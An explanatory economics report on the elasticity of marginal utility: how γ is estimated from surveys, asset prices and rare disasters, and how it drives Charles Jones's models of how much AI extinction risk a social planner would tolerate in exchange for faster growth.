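# The elasticity of marginal utility: how it is estimated and what it implies for tolerating AI risk

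## What the elasticity of marginal utility measures

The elasticity of marginal utility measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. It is the percentage fall in the value of one more unit of consumption when consumption rises by 1 percent. Economists use several Greek letters for it; this report uses γ (gamma). If γ is 2, a person whose consumption rises by 1 percent values the next dollar about 2 percent less. Governments use γ to compare costs today with benefits decades away, and to decide how much more weight to give money that goes to poor households. Financial economists use it to explain the returns that investors demand on shares. More recently, economists have used it in models that weigh faster growth from artificial intelligence against a chance that everyone dies, and the results depend heavily on whether γ is closer to 1 or to 2.

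### Utility and expected utility

Consumption is the money value of everything a person uses up in a year, from food to haircuts. Utility is a number economists use to represent how good an outcome is for a person. Marginal utility is the extra utility from one more unit of consumption, and almost every economist assumes that it diminishes as consumption rises. An extra $1,000 pays for a winter's heating in a household that lives on $10,000 a year, while a household that lives on $400,000 would hardly notice it.

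Most real choices involve uncertainty, and the standard way to handle it is to calculate each option's expected utility by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. A person who follows the theory picks the option with the highest total. If their marginal utility of money diminishes, they will be cautious about money without any further assumption. For example, they would turn down a $10,000 bet on a fair coin, because they would have spent the $10,000 they could lose on more pressing things than the $10,000 they could win, so losing would lower their utility more than winning would raise it.

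Utility has no natural unit. Doubling every utility number, or adding ten to each, doesn't change any choice between gambles. Rescaling utility in these ways doesn't change γ either, because γ is the ratio of the percentage change in marginal utility to the percentage change in consumption.

### The isoelastic formula

Nothing guarantees that γ is the same for a pauper and a billionaire. Economists usually assume that it is, because the assumption leaves them with a single number to estimate. The formula that results is isoelastic utility, which also goes by the names CRRA (constant relative risk aversion) and power utility. With c for consumption and u for utility:

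u(c) = c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), when γ is not 1

u(c) = log c, when γ = 1

The logarithm is the natural one. In both cases marginal utility is c^(−γ), or 1 divided by consumption raised to the power γ. If γ were zero, an extra dollar would be worth the same to everybody.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, puts average American consumption at around $40,000 a year. If a person at that level could consume ten times as much, an extra dollar would be worth 1/10 as much to them as before if γ is 1, 1/100 as much if γ is 2, and 1/1000 as much if γ is 3. If their consumption rose by only 10 percent, the extra dollar would be worth 0.91, 0.83 or 0.75 of what it was, so the choice of γ would make little difference. The choice matters mainly when consumption changes by a large multiple, as enthusiasts expect it to with advanced AI.

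### Risk, time and inequality

In the standard model the one number γ stands for three attitudes that most people would think of as separate.

The first is dislike of risk. Suppose someone has an even chance of permanently doubling or halving their consumption. On average, the gamble leaves them at 1.25 times what they have now. Their sure equivalent is the certain level of consumption they would like as much as the gamble. For γ = 2 the utility formula becomes −1/c, so doubling gives −0.5, halving gives −2, and the average is −1.25, which is the utility of consuming 0.8 of today's level with certainty. For γ = 1 the sure equivalent is 1.0, so this person is indifferent between the gamble and their current consumption. For γ = 10 it is about 0.54, so this person would permanently give up 46 percent of their consumption to avoid a gamble whose worst outcome is a loss of 50 percent. Economists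 call γ in this role relative risk aversion, the strength of a person's dislike of gambles over a given fraction of their consumption.

Time comes in because people expect to be richer later. A dollar saved today buys consumption at a date when the saver already has more, and when the dollar is therefore worth less to them. To make saving worthwhile, the interest rate has to cover that fall in value as well as the saver's plain impatience. With g for the annual growth of consumption, marginal utility falls by about γ × g each year, and so

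interest rate = impatience + γ × growth.

This is the Ramsey rule, which the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey worked out in 1928. It can serve as a description of how savers behave or as advice to a government on how to value the future. Britain uses it as advice. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* sets γ at 1, growth at 2 percent a year, and impatience and the risk of catastrophe together at 1.5 percent, for a discount rate of 3.5 percent. At that rate, a benefit of £1 million thirty years away is worth about £356,000 today. If γ were 2 and the rest stayed the same, the rate would be 5.5 percent and the same benefit would be worth about £201,000. A higher γ lowers the value of the future here only because the people living in it will be richer.

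The rule also predicts how savers respond to interest rates. If the interest rate rises by one percentage point, a person who follows the rule will plan for consumption to grow 1/γ percentage points faster. This response is the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, ψ (psi), which measures how much people shift consumption between periods when the interest rate changes. Under isoelastic utility, ψ equals 1/γ, so someone with a γ of 2 has a ψ of one half and shifts their consumption rather little.

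The remaining use of γ concerns inequality. Economists imagine a social planner who chooses for everyone so as to maximise total expected welfare. If all people share the same isoelastic utility, the planner values a dollar given to one person 2^γ times as much as a dollar given to someone with twice the income: twice as much at γ = 1, four times at γ = 2 and eight times at γ = 3. In *Diminishing Marginal Utility Revisited*, Kimball, Reck and colleagues (2024) asked a sample of Americans whether $1,000 would make a bigger difference to a family with an income like theirs than $4,000 would to a family with twice that income. A person who considers the two equal has a γ of 2. A person who considers the $1,000 equal to $8,000 for the richer family has a γ of 3.

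The usual link between one person's gambles and a planner's choices is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026) explains that Harsanyi assumed that individuals and the planner all follow expected utility and that the planner respects individuals' preferences. Under these assumptions, social welfare is a weighted sum of individual utilities. Adding up welfare across time takes several more assumptions. Prioritarians reject the plain sum because they hold that a gain in utility itself matters more when it goes to someone badly off. A prioritarian planner would therefore care about inequality more than γ alone implies.

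There are good reasons to doubt that a single number can describe attitudes to risk, inequality and time. Atkinson and colleagues (2009), in *Siblings, not triplets*, asked over 3,000 people about all three and found their attitudes only weakly correlated. A 2005 survey of 278 people by Kimball and colleagues found a median γ of about 0.6 for choices over time, between 2.3 and 2.7 for inequality, and 4.7 for gambles over large parts of lifetime income. The questions were hypothetical and hard, so the exact figures are not very reliable, but that alone can't explain such wide gaps. British government guidance also uses different values, with a γ of 1 for time and 1.3 for inequality. Freeman and Groom, whose independent review the Treasury commissioned, recommend 1.25 for both, partly for simplicity. At that value, a person with half the income of another gets 2.4 times the weight. Economists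 who want to separate risk from time can use Epstein–Zin preferences, which have a different number for each.

### Why γ = 1 is a dividing line

If a person's consumption keeps doubling, isoelastic utility implies that each doubling adds 2^(1−γ) times as much utility as the one before. At γ = 1 that factor is 1, so every doubling adds the same amount and total utility grows slowly but without limit. When γ is below 1, each doubling adds more than the last.

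When γ is above 1, each doubling of consumption adds less utility than the one before. At γ = 2, on a scale where today's consumption is 1, the first doubling adds 1/2, the second 1/4 and the third 1/8. The infinite series sums to 1, so utility has a ceiling however much consumption grows. At γ = 3, each doubling adds only a quarter as much as the one before, and the ceiling is closer to today's level.

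For most purposes, the ceiling on utility doesn't matter. A pension fund or a tax authority deals with consumption that changes by a few percent, or at most by a few multiples, so the shape of the curve at a thousand times today's income doesn't affect its decisions. The ceiling becomes important when the potential gain in consumption is enormous, because that gain can't add more utility than the gap between today's utility and the ceiling.

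### The value of a year of life

γ alone does not determine the size of that space. The formula above compares levels of consumption, but a planner who faces a risk of death must also compare being alive with being dead. Jones sets the utility of death at zero and adds a constant, ū, to the utility of the living. The constant would not affect a choice between two gambles over income, but it matters a great deal here because it determines how much a person loses by dying. When γ is above 1, ū is also the ceiling on utility.

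Economists estimate ū from what people pay to avoid small dangers. The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the money people give up for small reductions in their risk of death, scaled up to one whole life. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a guidance page from the US Environmental Protection Agency, gives the standard example. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100, on average, to cut their risk of dying in the coming year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and one fewer of them would die, so the VSL is $10 million. The agency stresses that this figure does not measure what a group would pay to save a known individual from certain death.

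US agencies differ somewhat on the value of a statistical life. The EPA recommends $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which its analysts update to the year of each study. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

Jones uses a round value of $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old who might live another 40 years. That makes each year worth $250,000, or about six times the $40,000 that an average American consumes in a year. This ratio, v, is the value of a year of life measured in years of current consumption. In symbols, v = u(c) / (u′(c) × c), where u′(c) is marginal utility. Dividing by marginal utility turns utility into dollars, and dividing by consumption turns dollars into years of consumption. A year can be worth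 six times what a person spends in it because an extra dollar buys only the least urgent things, while a year of life includes everything the person enjoys, including the first and most valuable meals and nights under a roof.

If v is 6, γ determines how much better life could become. The following figures come from the isoelastic formula, with today's consumption set to 1 and the utility of death set to 0.

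| γ | Utility of a year today | At 10 times today's consumption | At 100 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 10.3 | 24 | none |
| 1 | 6 | 8.3 | 10.6 | none |
| 2 | 6 | 6.9 | 6.99 | 7 |
| 3 | 6 | 6.495 | 6.49995 | 6.5 |

At γ = 2, unlimited wealth would make a year of life only one sixth better than the average American's year is now. At γ = 1, a hundredfold rise in consumption would make it about three quarters better, and further increases would improve it more.

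The formula is not reliable at every income. At γ = 2, the same calculation gives negative utility, meaning a life worse than death, to anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year. Many people live on less than that and plainly do not consider their lives worse than death. Economists chose the curve for convenience and fitted it around ordinary incomes in rich countries, so its shape at a hundred times those incomes is as much an assumption as its shape at a tenth of them.

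A planner deciding about a dangerous AI still needs the utility curve to weigh a possible gain in consumption, perhaps larger than any in history, against some probability that everyone dies. The comparison depends on how much better a much richer life would be than the present one. Once v is known, γ determines this. In Jones's calculations, a planner with a γ of 1 therefore accepts roughly a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for rapid growth, while a planner with a γ of 2 accepts about one in twenty.

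## How growth-versus-extinction models turn the elasticity into a tolerated risk

The one-in-three and one-in-twenty figures come from two small models in Jones's 2023 working paper. In both, a social planner has an AI that speeds up economic growth but might kill everyone. In the first model, the planner chooses how many years to run the AI, and every year adds to the danger. In the second, the planner chooses only whether to switch the AI on, and the danger arises once, at that moment.

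Jones assumes that AI would raise growth to 10 percent a year, about five times the American average of the past 150 years. He chose such a high figure to be generous to AI. His first model uses extinction risks of 1 percent and 2 percent per year, figures he describes as "completely made up". The models are therefore useful mainly for showing how the answer changes with γ. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones cautions that his results are neither predictions nor prescriptions.

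### Running AI for a chosen number of years

Suppose that consumption grows at rate g while the AI runs, and that each year of running it carries a probability h of extinction. After T years, consumption has risen from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−hT). Jones simplifies by letting all of this happen at once. The planner picks T, humanity immediately faces the whole risk, and the survivors consume c every year from then on, with no further growth. Expected welfare is then proportional to

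e^(−hT) × u(c₀e^(gT)),

which is the chance of survival multiplied by the utility of a year at the new level of consumption.

Consider what one more year of AI would do. With probability h everyone loses a life that yields u(c) a year, so the expected loss is h × u(c). If they survive, consumption rises by g × c, and each extra unit is worth u′(c), so the gain is g × c × u′(c). The planner stops when the loss has grown as large as the gain. Setting the two equal and dividing by h × c × u′(c) gives

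u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = g / h.

The left side is v, the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. The planner therefore runs the AI until v equals the growth rate divided by the annual risk of extinction. With 10 percent growth and a 1 percent risk, that ratio is 10.

Since v is 6 for an average American today, the planner starts the AI. In the first year, each person faces a 1 percent chance of losing something worth six times their annual consumption, an expected loss of 6 percent of a year's consumption, while their consumption rises by 10 percent. As people get richer, an extra dollar means less to them and they would give up a larger share of their consumption to stay alive, so v rises. Once v reaches 10, the expected loss from another year of AI equals the gain.

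The number of people and the discount rate both drop out of the condition. According to a summary of Jones's lecture to Markus' Academy (2023), a Princeton series, the planner compares the value of the lost lives with the gain from growth at the margin, and a larger population or a longer future multiplies both by the same amount.

How quickly v rises from 6 to 10 depends on γ. The table sets today's consumption to 1. The row for γ = 1.5 is calculated from Jones's formula, because he does not report that case.

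| γ | Value of a year of life, v | Consumption when the planner stops | Years of AI | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + log c | 54.6 | 40 | 33% |
| 1.5 | 8√c − 2 | 2.25 | 8.1 | 8% |
| 2 | 7c − 1 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

For γ = 1, the logarithm of consumption has to rise by 4, which means consumption has to grow about 55-fold. American output per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870. At 10 percent growth, a 55-fold rise takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving 40 years at a 1 percent annual risk is e^(−0.4), or 67 percent. For γ = 2, v is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when c is 11/7. The planner then switches the AI off after consumption has risen 57 percent, more than 35 years earlier than when γ = 1. Most of the drop in risk comes just above γ = 1. Going from 1 to 1.5 removes about 25 percentage points, and going from 2 to 3 removes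 only two.

The 33 percent is the risk the planner chooses when free to stop at the best moment, but they would accept more if the only alternative were no AI at all. In that case, a planner with a γ of 1 would be willing to run AI for up to about 95 years, which carries a 61 percent chance of extinction. For γ = 2, the limit is about ten years, with a chance of just under 10 percent.

#### When the annual risk is 2 percent

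If the annual risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the ratio of growth to risk falls to 5. A year of life is already worth 6 times a year's consumption, so the expected loss from even the first year of AI is 12 percent of a year's consumption, which exceeds the 10 percent gain. The planner therefore never switches the AI on for any γ in Jones's table, including log utility.

The reason is that Jones adjusts the constant ū so that v is 6 today whatever γ is. γ therefore affects how v changes as consumption rises, but not whether the first year is worthwhile. With 10 percent growth, the break-even annual risk is 10/6, or about 1.7 percent. A planner with a γ of 1 goes from accepting a one-in-three gamble to accepting none over a range of annual risks far narrower than the disagreement among experts. Using this model to decide about AI would require knowing the annual risk to within a fraction of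 a percentage point, and nobody knows it that precisely.

Jones leaves aside values of γ below 1, which give a different result. At γ = 0.5, utility eventually grows by about 5 percent a year while the AI runs, and the chance of survival shrinks by only 1 or 2 percent a year. Expected welfare therefore rises without limit the longer the AI runs, so the planner never stops it, even though extinction becomes almost certain. At the 2 percent risk, the first few years of running the AI lower expected welfare, but a planner who looks far enough ahead runs it anyway.

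#### Rich and poor, and growth without AI

The value of 6 is for an average American, and people at other incomes would choose differently. With γ = 2 and an annual risk of 2 percent, the average American wants no AI. Someone who consumes half as much would want about 5.4 years of AI and would accept a 10 percent chance of extinction to get them, because a year of their life is worth only 2.5 years of their consumption. Someone who consumes twice the average would refuse AI even at a 1 percent annual risk, because a year of their life is already worth 13 years of their consumption, above the stopping point of 10. Jones draws the same conclusion in general terms, and adds in the Stanford article that the entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than the average person.

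The model also overstates the benefit of AI because it assumes no growth without it. Tom Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024), which summarizes and extends Jones's paper, lets consumption grow by 2 percent a year when the AI is off and spreads the risk over the years in which it runs. In the near-logarithmic case, with γ = 1.01, these changes cut the best running time from 37 years to 15 and the total chance of extinction from about 31 percent to 14 percent. Houlden found much smaller effects in most other cases.

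### Taking the risk once

Jones's second model includes ordinary growth and doesn't rely on a made-up annual risk. The planner either adopts the AI permanently or never adopts it. Adoption raises annual growth from 2 percent to 10 percent, but with probability δ it immediately kills everyone. The model gives the highest δ the planner would accept.

Write U(without AI) for total welfare on the ordinary path and U(with AI) for total welfare if humanity adopts the AI and survives. Extinction has a welfare of zero, so adopting the AI is worth (1 − δ) × U(with AI) on average. The planner is indifferent when this equals U(without AI), which gives the tolerated risk:

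δ* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI).

If success would double total welfare, the planner would accept up to a 50 percent chance of extinction. If success would raise welfare by 5 percent, they would accept up to just under 5 percent.

To find the two totals, Jones adds up the utility of everyone alive in each future year, giving later years less weight. He sets impatience minus the birth rate at 1 percent and the death rate at 1 percent, which add up to an effective discount rate of 2 percent. At that rate, a constant 1 unit of utility a year forever is worth 1/0.02, or 50. A stream that starts at 1 and shrinks at a rate of g a year is worth 1/(0.02 + g).

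With γ = 2, the utility of a year is 7 − 1/c. The calculation has three steps.

- A life at the ceiling of 7 for ever would be worth 7/0.02 = 350.
- Without AI, people fall short of the ceiling by 1/c, which starts at 1 and shrinks by 2 percent a year as consumption grows. This shortfall is worth 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 25, so U(without AI) = 350 − 25 = 325.
- With AI, the shortfall shrinks by 10 percent a year and is worth 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 8.3, so U(with AI) = 350 − 8.3 = 341.7.

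The tolerated risk is therefore 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent. The same steps give the other rows below, where welfare is measured in years of today's consumption per person now alive. Jones reports results for γ = 1.01, 2 and 3. The exact logarithmic case, γ = 1, follows from the same assumptions.

| γ | Welfare without AI | Welfare at 10% growth | Tolerated risk at 10% growth | Welfare with infinite consumption | Tolerated risk with infinite consumption |
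|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 350 | 550 | 36% | infinite | any risk below 100% |
| 1.01 | 349.5 | 538.1 | 35% | 5,300 | 93% |
| 2 | 325 | 341.7 | 4.9% | 350 | 7.1% |
| 3 | 316.7 | 322.7 | 1.9% | 325 | 2.6% |

Welfare without AI hardly changes from row to row, so humanity has about the same amount to lose whatever γ is, and the rows differ almost entirely in how much it could gain. After 30 years of 10 percent growth, people would consume 20 times as much as today, compared with 1.8 times on the ordinary path. With γ = 1, that eleven-fold advantage makes a year of life 36 percent better. With γ = 2, it makes the year only 8 percent better, because people on the ordinary path have already met most of the wants that money can meet.

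Extinction takes away all of u(c), not just the utility from the last and least valuable part of consumption. A higher γ therefore shrinks the gain from growth without shrinking the loss from extinction. If AI also lengthened lives, the planner would tolerate more risk, because longer lives and extinction are in the same units. Jones finds that halving the death rate raises the tolerated risk for γ = 2 to 29 percent. A planner who discounted the future less would tolerate less risk in exchange for faster growth alone.

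Jones's planner also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, and a planner who agreed with them would accept less risk at every γ. The planner also cannot wait while researchers make the AI safer. Jones suggests that delay could be the best policy while the risk is still falling, and that the calculation would apply once the risk stopped falling.

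### The numbers in the published version

The results for γ = 2 seem to have changed between the working paper and the published article, *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024), which appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights* in December 2024. The working paper's figure for γ = 2 was 4.9 percent. In slides for *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), Jones summarizes the published findings as a 33 percent risk under log utility and "2% or less" for a γ of 2 or 3.

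A likely cause is a change in how the second model treats future generations. In April 2024, Houlden described a version in which the planner discounts the welfare of future generations at one rate and individuals discount their own later years at another. If the planner's rate is low, people born long from now count for more. Those people will be rich even at 2 percent growth, so they would gain less from AI, and very little if γ is 2. The often-quoted one-in-twenty figure for γ = 2 therefore applies to the working paper, and the published article probably implies something closer to one in fifty. The gap between γ = 1 and γ = 2 is, if anything, wider than in the working paper.

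### Infinite consumption

Some economists have explored models in which AI leads to a singularity, where consumption becomes infinite within a finite time. Jones includes the extreme case in which this happens on the day the AI arrives. With γ = 2, welfare then reaches its ceiling of 350, so the tolerated risk is 1 − 325/350, or 7.1 percent. That is only about two percentage points more than the planner tolerates for 10 percent growth.

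For any γ above 1, the tolerated risk in this case is the product of two fractions:

δ* = [1 / (1 + (γ − 1) × v)] × [1 / (1 + (γ − 1) × g₀ / r)],

where g₀ is growth without AI and r is the effective discount rate. The first fraction is the share of the ceiling that people are missing today. With γ = 2 and v = 6, this is one seventh. The second is the part of that gap which ordinary growth would leave open, weighted by the discount rate, and here it is one half. One seventh of one half is 7.1 percent. With γ = 3 the fractions are one thirteenth and one third, which gives 2.6 percent.

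The 93 percent for γ = 1.01 needs some care. Utility has a ceiling in this case too, at almost 18 times the utility of a year today, but people approach it very slowly. Consumption would have to double 100 times to get them halfway there, which would take about 700 years even at 10 percent growth. The difference between 35 percent and 93 percent therefore comes entirely from levels of consumption that nobody has experienced.

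With γ at 1 or below, utility has no ceiling, and infinite consumption gives infinite utility. Any chance of an infinite gain has infinite expected value, so the planner accepts every risk short of certain extinction. If γ is 0.8 or less, 10 percent growth forever makes total welfare infinite at Jones's discount rate even without a singularity, and the planner would accept a 99 percent chance of extinction in exchange for it.

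### Jones's reason for preferring a γ above 1

Jones writes that this last result "strikes me as unappealing", and that his reaction is consistent with a large economic literature that concentrates on γ above 1. Most readers will probably share the reaction, but it isn't evidence about γ. If γ describes how fast the value of extra consumption falls for actual people, a planner's absurd conclusions about infinite wealth can't change γ.

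The absurd conclusion also assumes that consumption could become infinite, that the utility curve which fits ordinary incomes continues unchanged forever, and that a planner should maximise expected utility even when one of the outcomes is infinitely good. A person who finds the conclusion unacceptable can reject any of these assumptions and keep a γ of 1. Suppose utility is logarithmic up to 1,000 times today's consumption and flat after that. With Jones's other numbers, a planner would then accept a 46 percent risk of extinction for an immediate jump to that level of consumption, and a 28 percent risk for 10 percent growth. The planner would no longer accept every risk, however high, but would still tolerate a very large one. Only a higher γ at more modest levels of consumption would reduce it.

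The reaction would count for more if γ were an ethical choice about how a planner should weigh gains to the rich, since people test ethical principles against their judgments about cases. Even then, a judgment about infinite consumption mostly concerns the far end of the utility curve, and a planner can't use it to work out how much better life would be at ten times today's income.

The literature Jones appeals to is a better reason, provided that economists use values above 1 because of the evidence and not for convenience. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find the same divide at γ = 1 in their own model, and they prefer a value above 1 because most of the estimates of individual risk aversion they cite exceed 1. Jones's 2025 paper on how much to spend on reducing AI risk simply assumes γ = 2. Growiec and Prettner also warn that the isoelastic formula uses the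 same parameter for people's willingness to shift consumption between years and humanity's willingness to risk extinction, and that nobody has established that the two are related.

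## Estimates from asset prices and the equity premium puzzle

The highest estimates of γ come from the stock market. For more than a century, American shares have returned far more, on average, than safe government debt. This difference is called the equity premium. In the standard model, only a strong dislike of risk could have kept people from buying more shares until most of the premium disappeared, so economists can infer investors' γ from its size. The usual calculation gives a γ of about 25. In Jones's model of a one-time risk, a planner with a γ that high would refuse a 1 in 3,000 chance of extinction even in return for infinite consumption.

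### How the premium depends on γ

Shares are risky in this model because they tend to lose money in recessions, when people are consuming less and an extra dollar is worth more to them. Insurance pays out after a loss, so people buy it even though they get back less on average than they pay in. People hold shares only if they expect a higher return than a safe asset offers. The higher γ is, the more an extra dollar is worth in bad times, and the larger this premium has to be.

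Suppose an investor consumes one dollar less this year and buys shares with it. The cost is this year's marginal utility, u′(c₀). Next year the shares are worth R dollars, each of which adds u′(c₁) to utility. If β is the weight the investor puts on next year's utility, they will keep buying until cost and expected gain are equal:

u′(c₀) = β × E[R × u′(c₁)],

where E stands for the average over everything that might happen. This is the consumption Euler equation. It holds for safe assets as well as for shares, and subtracting one version from the other gives

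E[(R_shares − R_safe) × u′(c₁)] = 0.

With isoelastic utility, u′(c₁) is proportional to (c₁/c₀)^(−γ), which is roughly 1 − γ × growth when growth is small. Substituting this and dropping terms that become negligible over short periods leaves

premium ≈ γ × covariance of consumption growth with the excess return on shares.

The covariance measures how strongly the two move together. It equals their correlation multiplied by the standard deviation of each.

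The classic data come from *The Equity Premium* (Mehra and Prescott, 1985). Between 1889 and 1978, after inflation, American shares returned 6.98 percent a year and short-term safe debt returned 0.80 percent, a premium of 6.18 percentage points. *The consumption of stockholders and nonstockholders* (Mankiw and Zeldes, 1991) applies the formula to these data. The correlation between consumption growth and excess returns was 0.40, and their standard deviations were 3.6 percent and 16.7 percent. The covariance is therefore about 0.40 × 0.036 × 0.167 = 0.0024, and dividing the premium by it gives a γ of about 0.062/0.0024, or 26.

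That figure is very imprecise. Share returns vary so much that even ninety years of data leave a standard error of 1.76 percentage points on the average premium, which alone makes any γ from about 11 to 40 compatible with the data. Mankiw and Zeldes also note that annual averages understate how closely consumption and share prices move together, and correcting for this lowers γ to 17.5. The estimate rises to 89 with data from 1948 to 1988, because consumption was much steadier in that period and the premium was higher, at 8 percent.

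Mankiw and Zeldes illustrate such values with an even chance of consuming $50,000 or $100,000. A person with a γ of 20 would swap this gamble for a certain $51,858, and a person with a γ of 30 would accept $51,209, but hardly anyone is that cautious.

### The risk-free rate puzzle

A high γ also makes the wrong prediction about safe interest rates. By the Ramsey rule, it raises the interest rate whenever consumption is growing. Uncertainty works in the other direction, because people who fear a bad year put money aside for it. With both effects,

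safe rate ≈ impatience + γ × growth − ½ × γ² × variance of growth.

Mehra (2003), in *The Equity Premium*, calculates the risk-free rate for a γ of 10 and impatience of 1 percent a year. Impatience adds 1 percentage point, growth adds 17.2 and caution subtracts 6.2. The total is about 12 percent, which he converts to an annual rate of 12.7 percent. In the table, the risk-free rates for other values of γ come from the same formula, and the premiums are calculated from the covariance of 0.0024.

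| γ | Certain amount worth as much as an even chance of $50,000 or $100,000 | Predicted premium | Predicted safe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $70,711 | 0.2% | 2.7% |
| 2 | $66,667 | 0.5% | 4.3% |
| 3 | $63,246 | 0.7% | 5.8% |
| 5 | $58,566 | 1.2% | 8.4% |
| 10 | $53,991 | 2.4% | 12.7% |
| Observed, 1889–1978 | | 6.2% | 0.8% |

Over this range, raising γ brings the premium closer to the observed one but pushes the safe rate further from the observed one. Partly because of this tradeoff, Mehra and Prescott's own model does even worse than the premium column suggests. They allowed γ to be as high as 10 but kept only combinations in which the safe rate stayed between 0 and 4 percent, which in practice rules out a γ much above 2.5. Their shares are also claims on the whole economy's consumption, which is steadier than real dividends. The largest premium they could get was 0.35 percent. Changing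 the average growth rate or letting firms promise 90 percent of expected output to workers and lenders made almost no difference.

Because the caution term grows with the square of γ, an extreme value can bring the safe rate back down. Mehra shows that a γ of 48 fits both returns if people value next year's utility at only 55 percent of this year's. But with a γ that high, one extra percentage point of growth would raise the interest rate by 48 percentage points. South Korea grew much faster than the United States in the 1980s, but its real interest rates were not appreciably higher.

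Weil (1989), in *The Equity Premium Puzzle and the Risk-Free Rate Puzzle*, asked whether the equity premium puzzle arises because a single parameter governs attitudes both to risk and to shifting consumption over time. He used Epstein–Zin preferences, which separate risk aversion from ψ. The premium then depended almost entirely on risk aversion, while ψ mainly affected the safe rate. He could match both returns fairly well, but only with a risk aversion of 45. With a risk aversion of 1 and a ψ of 0.1, which he considered realistic, the premium was 0.45 percent and the safe rate was over 20 percent. Weil concluded that there are two puzzles: why shares pay so much if people are only moderately averse to risk, and why safe debt pays so little if people dislike shifting consumption between years.

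The Minneapolis Fed discussion paper *The Equity Premium* (1995) surveys a decade of attempts to explain the low safe rate and the large equity premium. It finds several plausible explanations for the low rate but none for the size of the premium.

### Whose consumption moves with the stock market

The calculation above uses average consumption, although most Americans at the time owned no shares. The Euler equation for shares applies only to people who have chosen how many to hold. If shareholders' consumption follows the market more closely than other people's, average consumption understates the risk they take.

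Mankiw and Zeldes checked this with the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running survey of American families. Of nearly 3,000 families interviewed in 1984, 27.6 percent owned shares. Among families with at least $10,000 in shares, the covariance between consumption growth and excess returns was almost three times that for all families, which lowered the implied γ from 100 to 35. If this threefold difference also held between 1890 and 1979, a γ of about 6 would explain the premium in those years.

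The evidence for this is thin. The survey asked only about spending on food and gave just 13 annual changes, and Mankiw and Zeldes had to sort families by their shareholdings in 1984, at the end of the period. Some of the families classed as shareholders probably owned no shares in the 1970s, so the true difference may be larger. Later work supports the same conclusion. Parker (2001) measured how consumption responds over the medium term, because people don't adjust their spending immediately when share prices change, and found that the risk measured this way accounts for most of the premium for households that own shares. *Asset Pricing With Heterogeneous Consumers and Limited Participation* reports that household data from 1982 to 1996 fit the premium with a low and plausible γ.

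Averages can also hide how unevenly a recession falls. Suppose total consumption drops by 2 percent and γ is 4. If everyone loses 2 percent, average marginal utility rises by 8 percent. If one household in twenty loses 40 percent and nobody else loses anything, it rises by 34 percent. Shares that fall in the second kind of recession are much riskier for people who don't know whether they will be among those hit. Mankiw (1986), in *The Equity Premium and the Concentration of Aggregate Shocks*, concluded that nobody can estimate risk aversion from aggregate data alone. The same premium is consistent with a high γ and evenly spread losses, or with a low γ and concentrated ones. Mehra accepts that permanent, uninsurable losses such as a ruined career could produce a high premium, but doubts that people's consumption varies enough to produce one with a low γ.

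A further drawback for a planner is that an estimate from shareholders describes a wealthy minority who chose to take this risk. The premium provides no evidence about the γ of people who own no shares.

### Rare disasters

Rietz (1988), in *The equity risk premium*, proposed that shareholders were being compensated for the risk of a crash that happened not to occur. By Mehra's account, Rietz's model needs a 1 percent annual chance that consumption falls by a quarter, and a γ of 10. Mehra and Prescott (1988) rejected this solution in a reply with the same title. Mehra later objected that the United States had seen no such fall in a hundred years. He added that real interest rates should have risen after the Second World War, as people stopped fearing another depression, but they didn't.

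The Harvard economist Robert Barro looked for the missing disasters in other countries. His *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century* (2006) lists every fall of 15 percent or more in output per person in 35 countries over the century. Excluding the demobilisations after the two world wars, there were 60 such falls, or 1.7 per country per hundred years, and they averaged 29 percent. American output per person fell by 31 percent between 1929 and 1933, and German and Greek output per person each fell by 64 percent in the Second World War.

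In Barro's model a disaster in which output falls by a fraction b adds approximately

probability × b × [(1 − b)^(−γ) − 1]

to the premium. Shares lose the fraction b, and the term in square brackets is the rise in the value of a dollar. With a γ of 4, a fall of 30 percent makes an extra dollar worth about 4 times as much, and a fall of 64 percent makes it worth 60 times as much. Barro also assumes that government debt loses as much as shares in 40 percent of disasters, because wartime inflation often wiped out its value. Only the other 60 percent of disasters add to the premium.

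Barro's formula, applied to his list of 60 contractions, gives a premium of 1.6 percent for a γ of 3, 3.6 percent for a γ of 4 and 8.4 percent for a γ of 5. Without disasters, a γ of 4 gives a premium of 0.16 percent, and γ would have to be 175 to produce the average premium of 7 percent that Barro finds across seven rich countries. Fear of disaster also makes people want safe assets, which at a γ of 4 lowers the return on government bills from almost 13 percent to less than 4 percent.

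Barro used values of 3 and 4, and a later paper, *Rare Disasters, Asset Prices, and Welfare Costs*, finds that this range fits both the premium and the safe rate when risk aversion and ψ are separate. Barro and Jin estimated the distribution of disaster sizes and combined it with a premium of about 5 percent, which excludes the extra risk that shareholders bear because companies borrow. They got γ close to 3, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 2 to 4. In Jones's model, a γ of 3 or 4 means tolerating a 1 to 2 percent risk of extinction in return for 10 percent growth.

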